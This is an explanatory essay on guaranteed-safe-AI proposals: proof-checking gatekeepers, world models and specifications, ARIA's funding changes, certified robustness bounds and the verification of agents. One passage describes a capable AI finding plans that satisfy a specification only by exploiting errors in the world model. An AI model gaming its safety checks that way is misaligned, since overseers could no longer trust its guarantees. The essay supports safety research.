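In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending proofs from software to an AI system's effects on the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. Developers of sufficiently dangerous or capable systems would have to show that they had such guarantees.

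If an AI ran a power grid, for example, the world model would describe the generators, the lines and the changes in demand. The specification might limit the chance of a major blackout to one in 10,000 per year. The AI could propose any control program, but a "gatekeeper" would let the program run only with a valid proof that it met the specification.

Critics mainly object that nobody can describe the physical world, or harm, precisely enough for a proof. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but only rough ones for what a new molecule will do in the body, and none that predict how a person will react to a persuasive message. A list of forbidden outcomes also leaves out any that its writers did not think of.

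To see how much this matters, let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the world model and the specification are right, and let δ be the chance that one of them is wrong in a way that matters. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, the overall limit is about 1 per cent, and a better proof would hardly change it. People can reduce δ only by gathering evidence about the world. A capable AI could also make δ larger. When it searches for a plan that satisfies the specification, it may find one that works only because of a mistake in the model. Poker programs had a similar problem when they trained on a simplified game and became easier to exploit in the real one.

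Defenders reply that engineers build reliable bridges using approximate models by adding a margin for error. Similarly, a proof can cover a set of world models, such as every grid in which demand stays between two limits. Ammann also describes systems in which a monitor checks for events that the model did not predict, and a backup controller can take over from the main one. Defenders accept that not every desirable property has a proof, but they argue that when a system does guarantee something, a written proof lets regulators and customers check the guarantee without trusting the developer.

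These are good replies for bridges and power grids, where we know from long experience roughly how wrong the models can be. They are much weaker for persuasion or biology, because nobody knows how large the margin should be.

Mathematics also limits what can be proved. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents. Like related results going back to the 1950s, it shows that any automatic checker that never passes an unsafe program must also fail to pass some safe ones. Developers can reduce the effect of this limit by writing programs that are easy to verify.

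Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested the proposal in practice. In April 2025 it was offering £18 million of a £59 million programme to develop the machine learning for a gatekeeper (ARIA, 2025). By November it had changed course because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI was improving too quickly for specialised systems to be the best investment. In a plan from May 2026, Ammann puts the money into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, makes cybersecurity the first application, and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Around the end of 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), which had covered guaranteed safe AI, also announced a greater focus on security.

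The verifier has advanced faster than ARIA expected, but much of the effort has moved to software, where models and specifications are easiest to write. The objection about the physical world still stands. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on the specifications as AI takes over the proofs. Specifications also involve choices about how much risk is acceptable and who bears it, and the programme is funding research on how the people affected could help make those choices.

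### What a worst-case bound would need

Researchers could calculate the exploitability of the poker program Cepheus because its strategy was fixed, the rules were complete, every result had an exact value and the calculation covered every opponent. Some AI systems meet these conditions for a narrow property. If a verified payment program refuses any purchase that would take an agent's total spending above £100, the agent can't spend more than £100 through it, whatever anyone tells the agent to do. The limit doesn't restrict the damage the agent could do with what it buys.

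Image classifiers have a closer counterpart to exploitability. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that labels 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent of the pictures stay correctly labelled however an attacker alters them, as long as no colour value changes by more than 2/255 of its range. It ran out of time before deciding another 6.6 per cent. The network's accuracy on these pictures against the best possible attack within that limit is therefore between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. Unlike the defences that passed their designers' tests and then failed against better attacks, this network cannot score below 66.0 per cent on these pictures while the attacker stays within the limit. The proof does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture.

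For a language model, even the range of inputs is hard to define. To verify the sentence classifier in the competition, researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, but other rewordings may fall outside it.

Harm has no exact value either. A developer could have a second network score each answer and try to prove that no input leads to a high score. Some of the competition's problems work this way. One network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier proves that the estimate is close to the request. If the second network estimates the distance wrongly, the proof is still valid, but the picture shows the car at the wrong distance.

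Agents are harder to verify because each action changes what they see next. The main competition checks only single responses, so networks that control a moving system have a separate one (Sasaki et al., 2026). To avoid following every possible sequence of actions, engineers look for a quantity that is low when the system is safe and falls at every step. For example, if a controller halves a drone's distance x from its target each second, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the drone must approach the target. A verifier has to check only one step, but for every possible state. The 275-parameter network in the competition comes with a quantity of this kind. It is hard to see what the quantity would be for an agent that reads email and writes code.
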